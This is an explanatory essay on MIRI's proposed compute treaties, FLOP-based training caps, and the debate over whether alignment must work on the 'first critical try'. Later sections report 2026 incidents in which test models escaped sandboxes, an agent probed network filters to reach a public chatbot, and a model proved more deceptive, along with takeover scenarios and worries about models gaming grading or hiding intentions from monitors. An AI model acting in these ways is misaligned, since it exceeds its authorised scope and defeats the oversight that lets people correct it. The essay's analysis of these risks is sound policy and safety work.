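# Compute treaties to halt frontier AI and the premise that alignment must work on the first try

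## The treaties, their authors and the technical terms

A compute treaty is a proposed international agreement to limit how much computing anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence system. The drafts discussed here come from private researchers, not governments. The fullest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI wants a halt, meaning a stop to training more capable general-purpose models, for decades if necessary. It wants this mainly because it believes the first AI able to defeat humanity has to be safe on the first try, since nobody would be able to correct a failure. Some people want similar controls for other reasons, such as fear of war, terrorism or mass unemployment.

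### How developers train and run a frontier model

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A service like ChatGPT runs on a neural network, which is in practice a very long list of numbers called weights. The weights determine what output the program gives for any input, and a large model has hundreds of billions or trillions of them. Engineers start with random weights and let an automatic procedure correct them, rather than writing them by hand.

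Most of the correcting happens in pre-training. The program takes a stretch of text, predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word), compares the prediction with the actual token, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Post-training then applies the same kind of correction to more selective material, such as model answers, human ratings, or problems whose solutions a computer can check, which turns the text predictor into an assistant. In MIRI's draft treaty, post-training also includes any new training of a model that existed before the treaty.

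Inference means running the finished model to get answers, without changing its weights any further. A treaty can ban new training and still allow inference on old models. MIRI's drafters rely on this when they promise that people could keep the AI services they already have.

Training and inference both run on AI chips, processors that perform many multiplications and additions at once. The usual yardstick is NVIDIA's H100, which can do 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and the drafters measure other chips in "H100-equivalents". Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, or roughly $30,000 each. Frontier training uses thousands of such chips at once, all working on the same set of weights, so they have to keep exchanging corrections over very fast cables. Inference needs much less traffic between chips, and inspectors might be able to exploit this difference.

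One multiplication or addition of this kind is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A FLOP count is a total, like kilometres driven; FLOP/s, the rating of a chip, is a speed. A standard rule of thumb puts the total for pre-training at

training compute ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens),

because each weight takes part in about two operations when the program makes a prediction and about four when it works out the correction. A model with 100 billion weights that trains on 1.7 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^12, or 10^24 FLOP.

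Both the 2023 draft treaty and MIRI's drafts would ban training outright at 10^24 FLOP, a one followed by 24 zeros. If all eight billion people alive did one sum per second without rest, they would need about four million years to do that many. A single H100 at its full rated speed would need 32 years. Ten thousand H100s would need a little over a day, though chips in real training runs work well below their rated speed. So 10^24 is far beyond a hobbyist's reach but quite modest for a large AI company. MIRI's *Summary* of its agreement estimates that, as of 2025, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP, starting with GPT-4.

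A FLOP count measures how much arithmetic a developer uses, which is only loosely tied to the resulting model's ability. Developers keep finding better methods and better data, so the same ability takes less arithmetic every year. This trend is called algorithmic progress, and it is why the treaties do more than count FLOP.

### Superintelligence and alignment

Superintelligence, or ASI for artificial superintelligence, usually means AI far better than humans at all cognitive tasks. To give the term a usable legal meaning, MIRI's drafts define ASI as any AI with enough superhuman ability to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This is difficult to use as a legal test because nobody can measure that ability before training the system, and a positive result afterwards would come too late. The drafters therefore include a presumption that any AI development that breaks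 the training limits without authorisation is an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. The definition describes the danger the treaty is meant to prevent, but in practice the treaty restricts AI development almost entirely through its FLOP limits.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers, or humanity, intend. In ordinary software, an engineer can look for the lines of code that cause unwanted behaviour and rewrite them, but a neural network has no such lines. Researchers can sometimes find patterns in the weights that go with particular inputs or outputs, but Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can edit a model to give it a chosen goal, or be certain how it will act in situations unlike its training. They point to failures on problems they consider much easier. Users can still get models to produce material that developers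 tried to block by wording requests in certain ways, and models still exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users despite developers' efforts to prevent it.

These examples show that present methods are unreliable, but not that alignment will fail in a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say they won't defend that claim in full. They argue instead that even a 10% chance of extinction, a figure they attribute to many experts, would justify a halt.

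### The documents, 2023 to 2026

The first paper in the sequence is *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023). Its title page names only Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture. *Taking control* (2023), a companion policy paper, also credits it to Miotti alone, but *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) credits it to Miotti and Wasil.

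The draft is short, with fourteen articles. States would ban systems above one compute threshold and regulate those between it and a lower one. They would also ban human-level AI outright, however it was developed. The draft leaves much of the enforcement unspecified. States would report their own large concentrations of chips and promise to negotiate an enforcement agency later. In one respect the draft is stricter than anything MIRI has since written, because it prohibits possessing and using systems above the upper threshold as well as developing them. Read literally, that would have outlawed GPT-4, which was already on the market.

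MIRI came to policy at about the same time. It was founded in 2000 and had spent many years on technical alignment research. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) dates MIRI's turn towards policy and public communication to mid-2023. Early work by its *Technical Governance Team* included comments on American proposals, such as reporting rules for developers of advanced models. The earliest MIRI treaty text appears to be from September 2025, although people sometimes speak of one from 2024. The substantial document from that year is a report on verification.

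That report is *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), by Scher and Thiergart. It contains no articles for states to sign. The question behind it is how the United States and China could each confirm that the other was keeping a bargain on AI, and the authors work through three cases:

- locating AI chips
- confirming that known chips are not carrying out a large training run
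- confirming that a model under evaluation is the real one

They think verification is probably feasible given strong political will, using physical inspection in place of technology that does not exist yet, though most of their methods would need years of research first. They chose limits on training compute mainly as a convenient example. They suggest that development might ideally depend on international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, but they judge the science of AI safety too immature for that. A year later Scher was lead author of a treaty centred on compute limits. The views in the 2024 report are its authors', not MIRI's.

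*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, from May 2025, supplies the strategy. Barnett and Scher compare four futures:

- **Off Switch and Halt.** Countries build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI development, and at some point use them.
- **US National Project.** The American government races to build advanced AI and takes control of its development worldwide.
- **Light-Touch.** Companies carry on much as they do now.
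- **Threat of Sabotage.** Rival states hold each other back by threatening to wreck each other's projects.

They favour the first and consider the risks of the other three unacceptable. The Off Switch is the capacity to stop, and the Halt is the decision to use it. Someone who doubts that alignment is hard could still want the capacity, and Barnett and Scher make that case explicitly. They also acknowledge that their favoured option is hard to implement, slow to deliver the benefits of AI, and "not a complete strategy". Most of the document is a list of about 400 open research questions. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, July 2025) followed it and outlines the technical measures a coordinated halt would need.

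In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and it calls for an international ban. The book's website includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, whose authors warn that they are not policymakers and not well versed in international law.

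Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta developed the November 2025 draft from that text, and MIRI announced it on 18 November. Long stretches match the September version closely, including the training thresholds and the deadline for declaring chips. The largest change is that a coalition under a council of the United States and China makes the decisions, instead of a new international agency open to all member states. The treaty text is in the appendices of the full online report. The version that appeared in July 2026 in the proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) contains the argument for the agreement but refers readers elsewhere for the appendices.

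### The fifteen articles of the November 2025 draft

Article I commits each state not to build superintelligence or let anyone under its jurisdiction do so. Article II defines the terms, and Article III sets up the council and a technical body beneath it. Article IV bans the largest training runs and puts medium-sized ones under supervision, while Article XIII lets the technical body test permitted models to see whether the limits need to change. Article V gives states 120 days to bring every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared, monitored sites, and Article VI extends the tracking to the factories that make new chips. Article VII provides for continuous monitoring of what the chips are doing, and Article X covers intelligence gathering, whistleblower protection and short-notice inspections. Article VIII restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer or make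 cheating easier to hide, and Article IX provides for interviews with researchers and penalties for violations. Article XI covers disputes, Article XII permits enforcement measures ranging from sanctions to military strikes on AI facilities, and Article XV requires a state that leaves to give up its large chip clusters or make them inoperable. Article XIV sets the rules for amendment, with a review conference every three years.

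Scher and colleagues write that many of the numbers in their agreement are their best estimates and that readers should treat them "only as guesses". They included the numbers in the main text to make the proposal concrete, but expect that such details would probably be set outside a real treaty, as the details of nuclear inspections are set outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They also note that the arms-control precedents they attach to the articles show that states can adopt measures of that kind, but not that the measures would work for AI. They thought the agreement would be technically sufficient to hold off superintelligence if states adopted it at the time of writing, in late 2025, and warned that further advances in AI could weaken it.

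They also say plainly that the political will is absent, judging that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. They concede that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, risking the exposure of secrets to inspectors, and creating powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. So they sketch a gradual route in which the two governments begin with joint declarations and chip tracking, then notify each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate binding limits. MIRI adds that governments often lack the will for a policy until they suddenly find it, perhaps after a crisis or a near miss. That does happen, but we can't predict from that when it would happen here, and the drafters themselves say that every year of delay makes the agreement harder to verify.

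## The claim that alignment must work on the first try, and the steps from it to a halt

Engineers usually make a technology safe by building a version, finding out how it fails, and building a better one. MIRI's case for a treaty depends on the claim that nobody can do this with the first AI able to defeat humanity.

The claim has two parts, and people on both sides of the argument tend to conflate them. The first is finality, meaning that no one will be able to fix that AI and try again if it turns out to be misaligned. The second is poor transfer, meaning that experience with weaker systems doesn't carry over well enough to prevent the failure. A person can accept finality and reject poor transfer, and the best-known critics of the premise do roughly that.

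### Yudkowsky's statements of the premise

Yudkowsky put the premise in its familiar form in June 2022, in his essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches humans across all kinds of mental work.) In point 3 of the list, he writes that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", meaning the first time they run an AI intelligent enough to kill everyone if it is unaligned. He grants that developers can learn a lot from weaker systems first, but a bad enough mistake with a stronger one would kill them before they could learn from it. He thinks that with unlimited retries, humanity would find out within a hundred years which ideas work, so he doesn't regard alignment as impossible and blames most of the danger on the lack of retries.

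The lack of a second try wouldn't by itself make failure likely. In later points on the list, Yudkowsky gives reasons to expect failure. Developers have to train an AI while it is still too weak to be dangerous, so any good behaviour they instil has to survive a large change in conditions. Some problems may also stay hidden until late. An AI that behaves well only because it can't yet get away with anything else will look the same in tests as one that will always behave well.

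In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the first-try problem as a gap between Before and After. Before, the AI can't kill everyone and can't stop people from changing its goals. After, it must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed. Researchers can run their tests only Before, but the results have to hold After. They argue that gradual progress doesn't close the gap, because at some point an attempt to take over still goes from hopeless to promising.

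Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), a long and often angry post. He complains that most AI safety people outside MIRI misunderstand phrases like "you only get one try", and he uses three historical cases to explain what he means.

He answers people who expect to install corrections afterwards by pointing out that a repair mechanism can't fix a fault that disables it. His example is the Viking 1 lander. NASA's engineers couldn't physically reach a machine on Mars, so they built it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982, after the lander had worked for six years, they sent an update to help with its ageing battery and accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive updates, including one to undo the mistake, and NASA never regained contact.

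He answers people who rely on testing with the example of Mars Observer, an $813 million probe that NASA launched in 1992. The engineers had earlier probes to learn from, vacuum chambers to test in, and physics they understood more or less exactly. But they lost contact 330 days into the flight, three days before the probe was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapour leaked past a valve during eleven months in zero gravity, which no test on Earth had reproduced, and that the mixture exploded when the engine restarted.

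Yudkowsky uses the Maginot Line to answer people who think experience of something similar will be enough. France began the fortifications in 1929 and designed them around the lessons of the First World War. Its commanders expected a German army to need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest, which would leave time to move troops up. The Germans got through faster, and France fell. France's earlier experience of fighting Germany hadn't prevented the mistake, and it was too late to build a longer line.

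Yudkowsky thinks AI is a harder case than any of these. He argues that you can't find out whether someone would steal a billion dollars by lending them ten dollars, because a clever thief would repay the ten. Similarly, developers can only experiment on AIs whose failures don't kill everyone, and such an AI can work out that it wouldn't win if it turned against humans. Safe tests therefore can't reproduce the situation in which an AI could win. He also says he has never wanted researchers to solve alignment by theory alone, although critics often attribute that view to him.

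We can't infer from three failures how often such projects fail. Viking 1 had landed safely and worked for six years before NASA lost it, a decent record for a machine that no technician could reach. But the cases do show that a project can have experience, testing and a way to send repairs, and still fail. Yudkowsky adds that NASA understood Mars Observer far better than anyone understands the inside of a neural network, and still lost it. I think his critics have to take that comparison seriously.

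### What Christiano, Marks and Carlsmith reply

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training models on human ratings, answered the 2022 list in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but objects that Yudkowsky often moves from this to claiming that experiments and failures before that point teach nothing. Christiano expects them to teach a lot. Researchers already have toy versions of alignment failures to study, and standards for understanding a model's internals that they can't yet meet but can work towards. He expects developers to keep training their systems as capability gradually rises, so he doesn't think alignment would have to survive a single leap from weak to strong systems. He also expects AI systems to speed up alignment research considerably before they become catastrophically dangerous.

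The two also disagree about deception. Yudkowsky had argued that an AI good at looking aligned would hide many of the later problems too. Christiano replies that researchers can study this deception in advance. In his view, if they fail to solve it, everyone dies regardless of the later problems, and if they solve it, they can see those problems and work on them.

Christiano still thinks powerful AI systems have a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, perhaps in something like a sudden coup, and that there may be no clear alarm beforehand. Companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it until it is too late. He concludes that this makes the institutional problem "vastly harder" but changes the scientific problem much less, so people could probably get the knowledge they need but may not stop to get it.

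Sam Marks, then a mathematics graduate student moving into alignment research, raised similar objections. He thought the "first critical try" framing played down trial and error on non-critical tries. He also expected AIs to attempt deception before they were good at it, which would give researchers some chances to catch them and adjust.

In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that having only one try is worrying only in proportion to the chance of failure. Someone who runs a small experiment near a supervolcano gets no second chance if it sets off an eruption that ends humanity, but the experiment may still be reasonable because that outcome is so unlikely. People also sometimes get difficult new things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by learning enough in similar situations where less is at stake. Carlsmith thinks the real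 worry is that developers can't do this with AI, for instance because the AI would be working against their tests. He treats that as a separate claim that needs its own argument.

He also asks which AI has to be safe. He ties the critical try to the first "decisive strategic advantage", meaning the ability to kill or disempower all humans, and distinguishes four versions of it:

- One AI could take over alone.
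- Several AIs could take over together, and are able to coordinate.
- Several AIs would end up disempowering humanity if they all grabbed for power within a short period, even without coordinating.
- The same could happen over a long period, which gives people more time to notice each attempt and respond.

Carlsmith thinks people should try to keep the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single AI, so that none is ever in a position to take over. He is less hopeful about groups of AIs, because the world would probably need other AIs to hold a dangerous one back, and those AIs might join it. So on his account, humanity may be able to avoid the kind of critical try most people have in mind, but would find some other kinds hard to avoid if development continues.

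### What the 2026 exchange settled

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied to Yudkowsky's 2026 post by quoting Christiano, Marks and Carlsmith as examples of the mistake the post complained about. A long argument followed over who had misread whom. One commenter defended Yudkowsky by comparing his critics to someone who, when a painter asks whether she will sell enough paintings to cover the rent, replies that selling paintings brings in money. On this reading, the critics keep saying that researchers will learn something, which doesn't answer Yudkowsky's question of whether they will learn enough.

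That seems a fair criticism of Christiano's 2022 wording, but less fair to the other two. Another commenter reread the 2022 list and found it extremely negative about what safe experiments could teach. They thought Christiano's paraphrase was mildly exaggerated and Marks's was accurate, and noted that Carlsmith hadn't been summarising Yudkowsky.

Marks then restated his view in a comment under Yudkowsky's post. At each level of capability, he wrote, there is some probability of a catastrophe that humanity can't recover from, so there will be critical tries. But he argued that this probability depends a good deal on how people use less capable AIs beforehand, whether for alignment research, for strengthening the world's defences, or for as much other useful work as is safe. How much this helps depends on how long people have with the weaker systems, how well they use the time, and how closely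 those systems resemble the dangerous ones. Marks thought Yudkowsky modelled these factors badly in his writing. He called their remaining disagreement quantitative and said the post hadn't changed his mind about it.

The exchange made clear that Yudkowsky doesn't claim nothing can be learned from weaker systems, and that the critics he was answering don't deny that some failures would be final. They still disagree about how far work on weaker systems reduces the chance of catastrophe with stronger ones. Yudkowsky gave historical cases and Marks listed relevant factors, but neither side offered a method for estimating that reduction.

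A commenter from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, pointed out that "first" is a matter of degree. The first rocket into orbit is clearly a first try, while a flight in a capsule identical to ten that have already flown safely hardly counts as one. An AI in real control of a research programme might differ from its tested predecessors in its design and training, it might be able to tell that it is no longer being tested, and its views might have changed after long exposure to new ideas.

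If humanity faced only one such try, the commenter would guess at about a two-thirds chance of success. But the commenter expects several, because each generation of AI would help build the next. If two independent tries each have a two-thirds chance of success, the chance that both succeed is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, which leaves a 5/9 chance of failure, or about 56%. Poor understanding, secrecy and above all the race between companies raise the commenter's estimate of failure to 80 or 90% if the companies carry on with their current plans. These are personal judgements, which the commenter admits to having no good way to calculate.

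According to the same comment, a try is no longer the first if developers have already run realistic tests in very similar conditions, and no longer critical if monitoring and backup safeguards keep a failure from becoming a catastrophe. International rules could help with both by giving developers time and easing the pressure to race. Even someone who thinks lessons carry over fairly well therefore has a reason to support a treaty.

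### The incidents of 2026

If lessons carry over well, fixing one failure should help prevent the next. In 2026 there were some chances to check this, at least for current models.

In July, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI said that models under test had escaped their sandbox, the closed-off environment they ran in, and compromised parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic's models also got into outside systems during tests, after someone accidentally left them with internet access. Meta disclosed in August that a model it was developing had hacked a third party's system. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news item on US Representative Ted Lieu's website, attributes the Meta incident to a set-up mistake by an independent testing company.

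OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold. It also expanded its monitoring, which had focused on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which models used tools. The new system is supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to stop the activity. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring needs about 20% as much computing as the inference being monitored.

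The next failure came on 20 September, when OpenAI was training an agent to find information using a stored copy of the web, without live internet access. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the search tool returned irrelevant results, so the agent wrote code to query other search engines. When that failed, it guessed that its task came from a known benchmark, downloaded the benchmark's questions from the stored web, and searched them for an answer. When that also failed, it began testing its network access, found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses, and reached a public chatbot. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* (2026) adds that the agent tested the connection with a simple question about France and then sent 18 more requests for help. The automatic stop didn't work, and staff ended the run by hand two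 and a half hours after they got the alert.

OpenAI admitted that its safety case had assumed the model couldn't reach the live internet. It stopped other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had checked the fix and attacked the system to look for more gaps. It added two layers of network blocking and limited web requests to approved sites. Training resumed on 1 October in offline environments, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). In a November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company said a central system could now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

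Christiano's and Marks's arguments suggest a fairly hopeful reading. The models misbehaved while they were too weak to do irreparable harm, people noticed, and the controls got better. The September incident was also much milder than the one in July, with 19 messages to a chatbot instead of a break-in at another company. This ordinary trial and error produced specific improvements that OpenAI might not otherwise have made.

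Yudkowsky's argument leads to a gloomier reading of the same facts. OpenAI rebuilt its safeguards after July, and within weeks a model found a gap the rebuilding had missed. The emergency stop then failed, much as the means of sending repairs failed on Viking 1. OpenAI was able to fix the stop because the agent was only trying to get help with a search task. The fix would have come too late if the agent had been able to do irreversible damage in two and a half hours.

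The incidents fit both readings, roughly as you would expect when the disagreement is about degree. None of these models could have defeated humanity, so the incidents can't show whether lessons learned Before still hold After. They show how well lessons carry over from one summer's models to the autumn's, which should be the easy case, and even there the record is mixed. Most of the lessons also concern network security and are less informative about what a model would do if it had a real chance of taking over.

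According to IANS, OpenAI decided not to resume training that model even though the training signal had correctly penalised the agent's behaviour. This concerns alignment more directly, because a penalty is the standard way to teach a model not to do something, and the company evidently didn't trust it to be enough. Monitoring has a related weakness, because it relies partly on the reasoning that models write out as they work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that this reasoning doesn't always reflect what a model is really doing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told the magazine that the company designs its training to minimise the chance of models learning to hide their intentions in this reasoning. If that stops working in a stronger model, a monitor that was reliable on weaker ones could fail without anyone noticing.

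OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra also supports both sides. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the company had dropped the planned October release because the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. The tests caught the problem before release, as Christiano and Marks would hope. But what OpenAI had learned from aligning earlier models hadn't been enough to prevent the problem, and tests would miss a misaligned model that behaved well only while being tested.

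The events also bear on Christiano's worry about institutions. OpenAI did stop some work twice, at real cost. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the August pause a positive sign and argued that a lab should get enough time to meet a safety standard, not a fixed delay. Andrew Freedman of the safety group Fathom thought the effort looked genuine, but said whether it lasted would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify. Axios observed in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

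Christiano has become more alarmed, or at least more specific. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Forbes Australia reported, he said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He was concerned that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. This is consistent with his position in 2022, which rejected Yudkowsky's view that transfer is poor but allowed for a world in which researchers could learn what they needed and companies pressed ahead without it. Someone can therefore reject that view and still think the risk is high.

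### Six steps from the premise to a treaty

Suppose the first-try premise is true. A global treaty to cap training and track chips still doesn't follow, because the argument for one needs four further claims. Set out in full, it has six steps:

1. Failure with the first AI able to defeat humanity is final.
2. Lessons from weaker systems carry over too poorly to prevent that failure.
3. Nobody can tell beforehand which training run will produce such an AI.
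4. One developer anywhere is enough to cause the catastrophe.
5. Time without frontier training lowers the risk.
6. Dangerous AI needs large amounts of special hardware.

The first-try premise consists only of steps 1 and 2. The other steps are claims about forecasting, competition, research and hardware, and people can accept or reject them whether or not they accept the premise.

Without step 3, developers could train right up to the dangerous level and stop there. Scher and colleagues argue that they can't, because the field has no reliable way to predict when a system will develop dangerous capabilities. Overshooting would also be hard to undo, because once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control the use of AI as well as its training, which takes much more intrusive measures. The critics mostly agree with step 3. Carlsmith says we won't necessarily know when the critical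 try is happening, and Christiano doubts there will be a clear alarm. OpenAI's experience is also consistent with step 3. It determined only on 7 August that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, when staff were already running the model. But uncertainty about where the dangerous level lies doesn't determine how far below it developers should stop. Someone who expects abilities to rise smoothly might be content to let developers advance in small, tested steps.

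Step 4 is the reason for making the agreement global. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably gain a couple of years. More developers also mean more chances of failure. If five developers each ran an independent 5% risk, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. (The figures are only for illustration.)

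People who accept finality can still challenge this step. If the world could keep itself strong enough to resist any single AI, as Carlsmith hopes, one reckless developer would be dangerous but not necessarily fatal. Scher and colleagues think some methods of attack, possibly including biological weapons, will be cheap to use and impractical to defend against. Yudkowsky thinks a world with several superintelligences would be no safer, since they could make a deal that left humans out. Who is right depends on the balance between attack and defence and on whether AIs can coordinate, not on whether researchers can learn from weaker systems.

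Step 5 fits awkwardly with the premise. During a halt, researchers could study only existing models and weaker ones. If lessons from such systems carry over poorly, as step 2 says, more years of studying them should help only a little. A halt would have to help mainly in other ways, such as by allowing time for better theory, stronger institutions, or ways of making humans more intelligent. Marks notes that Yudkowsky engages more with preparations of this kind, which don't depend on access to weaker AIs. Step 5 is therefore consistent with the premise, but it depends on progress in research that has produced few results so far.

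People who think lessons carry over well face the opposite difficulty. Each extra year of study is more useful to them, since Marks counts time with weaker systems among the things that make preparation work, but they also need fewer years. A long halt would also rule out the somewhat stronger AIs that Christiano expects to help with alignment research. Scher and colleagues answer that early AGIs may not be able to solve alignment quickly, and that more capable ones, which might, would be more dangerous to build. Researchers would also need these assistants to be either already aligned or safely under control, and Scher and colleagues think neither is likely. They would lift the halt only after years of success in alignment research, among other conditions.

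Step 6 makes the treaty enforceable, because inspectors can look for the thousands of chips that a frontier training run needs. If someone could build a dangerous AI on a laptop, a treaty about chip clusters would be useless, even though failure would be just as final and lessons would carry over just as badly. Scher and colleagues accept that algorithmic progress may undermine this step, and that other approaches to AI might need far less computing. Yudkowsky had written in the 2022 list that restraint by the leading developers would only postpone disaster unless hardware and software progress both came to a severe halt worldwide. MIRI's drafters try to meet that condition by restricting research as well as chips.

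### Arguing from a 10% chance of extinction

In MIRI's November 2025 paper, Scher and colleagues write that the hardest alignment problems will probably appear only at capability levels where humanity couldn't recover from a failure. But their stated case for a halt needs only the 10% chance of extinction that they attribute to many experts, not the full first-try premise. They compare this risk with those in industries such as nuclear power, where societies take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

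This argument still treats failure as final, since extinction is. But it replaces the claim that lessons from weaker systems transfer poorly with one that is easier to believe, that those lessons might not be enough. Christiano and Marks could both accept that claim, so the argument is better for persuading governments. This explains why a paper from MIRI can stop short of fully defending the view that made MIRI want a treaty.

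The evidence for the figure is thin, given how much the argument relies on it. The paper cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, assuming someone builds AI able to outperform humans at every task. Most of them therefore put the chance below 10%. The paper also quotes Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited living scientists, who puts the risk at 20%, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who gives a 10 to 25% chance of something going badly wrong on the scale of civilisation. These are opinions about slightly different outcomes, and there is no record of past cases to check them against. But even if a government thought the estimates were ten times too high, it would be left with a 1% chance of extinction and would still have strong reason to act.

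The figure alone doesn't determine what to do. Amodei gives a number in this range and runs a company that builds frontier models. Scher and colleagues explain such cases as a collective action problem, in which developers who fear the outcome keep going because others would continue without them. That is a reason to coordinate, but coordination could also mean licensing, shared safety standards or slower development. To get from 10% to a halt, a government has to believe that a halt would lower the risk by more than those alternatives, and by enough to justify delaying medical, scientific and economic benefits. The argument therefore depends more on step 5 here than it does in Yudkowsky's version. If disaster is nearly certain, almost any delay looks worthwhile, since the alternative is to lose everything soon.

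The difference matters most for how long a halt should last. As an illustration, if the risk is 10% today and would fall to 4% with a five-year halt or 3% with a thirty-year halt, the last 25 years would reduce it by one percentage point. That might still be worthwhile when the stakes are this high, but it would be much harder to win support for those years than for the first five. Scher and colleagues concede that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially. They want an agreement that can last for decades because nobody knows how hard alignment will be, and they would let world leaders end it sooner if a shorter halt came to look acceptable.

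## Caps on the computing used to train a model

If nobody can tell beforehand which training run will produce an AI able to defeat humanity, a treaty needs a limit that developers can identify before they start training and inspectors can check. Articles II and IV of MIRI's November 2025 draft treaty set such limits in floating-point operations (FLOP).

### The thresholds and the counting rules

A training run below 10^22 FLOP needs no permission, and nobody oversees it. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer must report the run in advance, get approval and accept monitoring. Above 10^24 the run is illegal unless it has an exemption. A stricter limit of 10^23 applies to post-training.

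The drafters meant the post-training limit mainly for models that already exist. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Anyone can download the weights of many of these, so a treaty can't stop people running them, but it can limit how much people improve them, because large improvements take a lot of chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3×10^24 FLOP to train its model DeepSeek-V3, then trained it further to reason through problems at length. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1, took about 4×10^24 FLOP in total. These figures are rounded, but the extra training probably took several times the 10^23 FLOP that the treaty would allow.

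The lower end of the supervised band is cheap to reach. Sixteen H100s running at half their rated 8-bit speed would do 10^22 operations in 7.3 days. That is about 2,800 chip-hours, or around $8,400 if a chip rents for $3 an hour. The same chips would need two years to reach 10^24, at a cost of roughly $840,000. A university group might therefore reach the bottom of the band in a week, while a small company would have to budget for the top.

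Chips compute faster but less precisely with shorter numbers. A developer could try to get around the cap by training with 8-bit numbers and arguing that each operation is only half of a standard 16-bit one. Under the draft, a run's total is therefore the number of operations done or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. A run of 10^24 8-bit operations counts as 10^24, and a run of 10^24 32-bit operations counts as 2×10^24 if each is worth two 16-bit ones.

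The definition of a training run is broad, covering anything that adjusts a model's weights, such as pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or a model practising against itself. But the definition has two weak points.

The first is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Producing those outputs is inference and changes no weights, so it doesn't add to the small model's training total. A developer could use an old model trained with 10^26 FLOP to teach a new one that stays below the cap. Officials couldn't detect this from the FLOP count, but they could still forbid it because the draft also regulates how developers generate training data.

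Article IV also sets its limits per run and doesn't say whether successive runs on the same model add up. Ten rounds of post-training at 9×10^22 FLOP would each be within the limit, but together they would total 9×10^23. Inspectors would see those ten rounds and could refuse them, but they wouldn't see a hundred rounds just under 10^22, which would add up to nearly 10^24. Those hundred rounds would take about two years on the largest set of chips that may stay outside monitored sites, so the chip rules limit the damage. A sentence saying that all training since the treaty counts towards a model's total would fix the problem more simply.

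### How a developer gets a run approved

For a run in the supervised band, the developer has to submit all the training code and data, and an estimate of the FLOP. Staff of the treaty's technical body get supervised access to the data, with a log of who looked at what, and they may refuse the run if the access is too limited. They also agree in advance on small changes the developer can make during the run. Once training starts, they can ask for saved copies of the model, including the final one, and can order a pause if the model's abilities or behaviour worry them.

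The code may use only methods on an approved list, the AI Technique Whitelist. Any new method is illegal until officials approve it, so they don't have to notice it before it is prohibited, as they would with a list of banned methods. Scher and colleagues think the list would also help detect forbidden research, since an unfamiliar algorithm in somebody's code would be evidence of it. The drawback is that harmless improvements also have to wait for approval.

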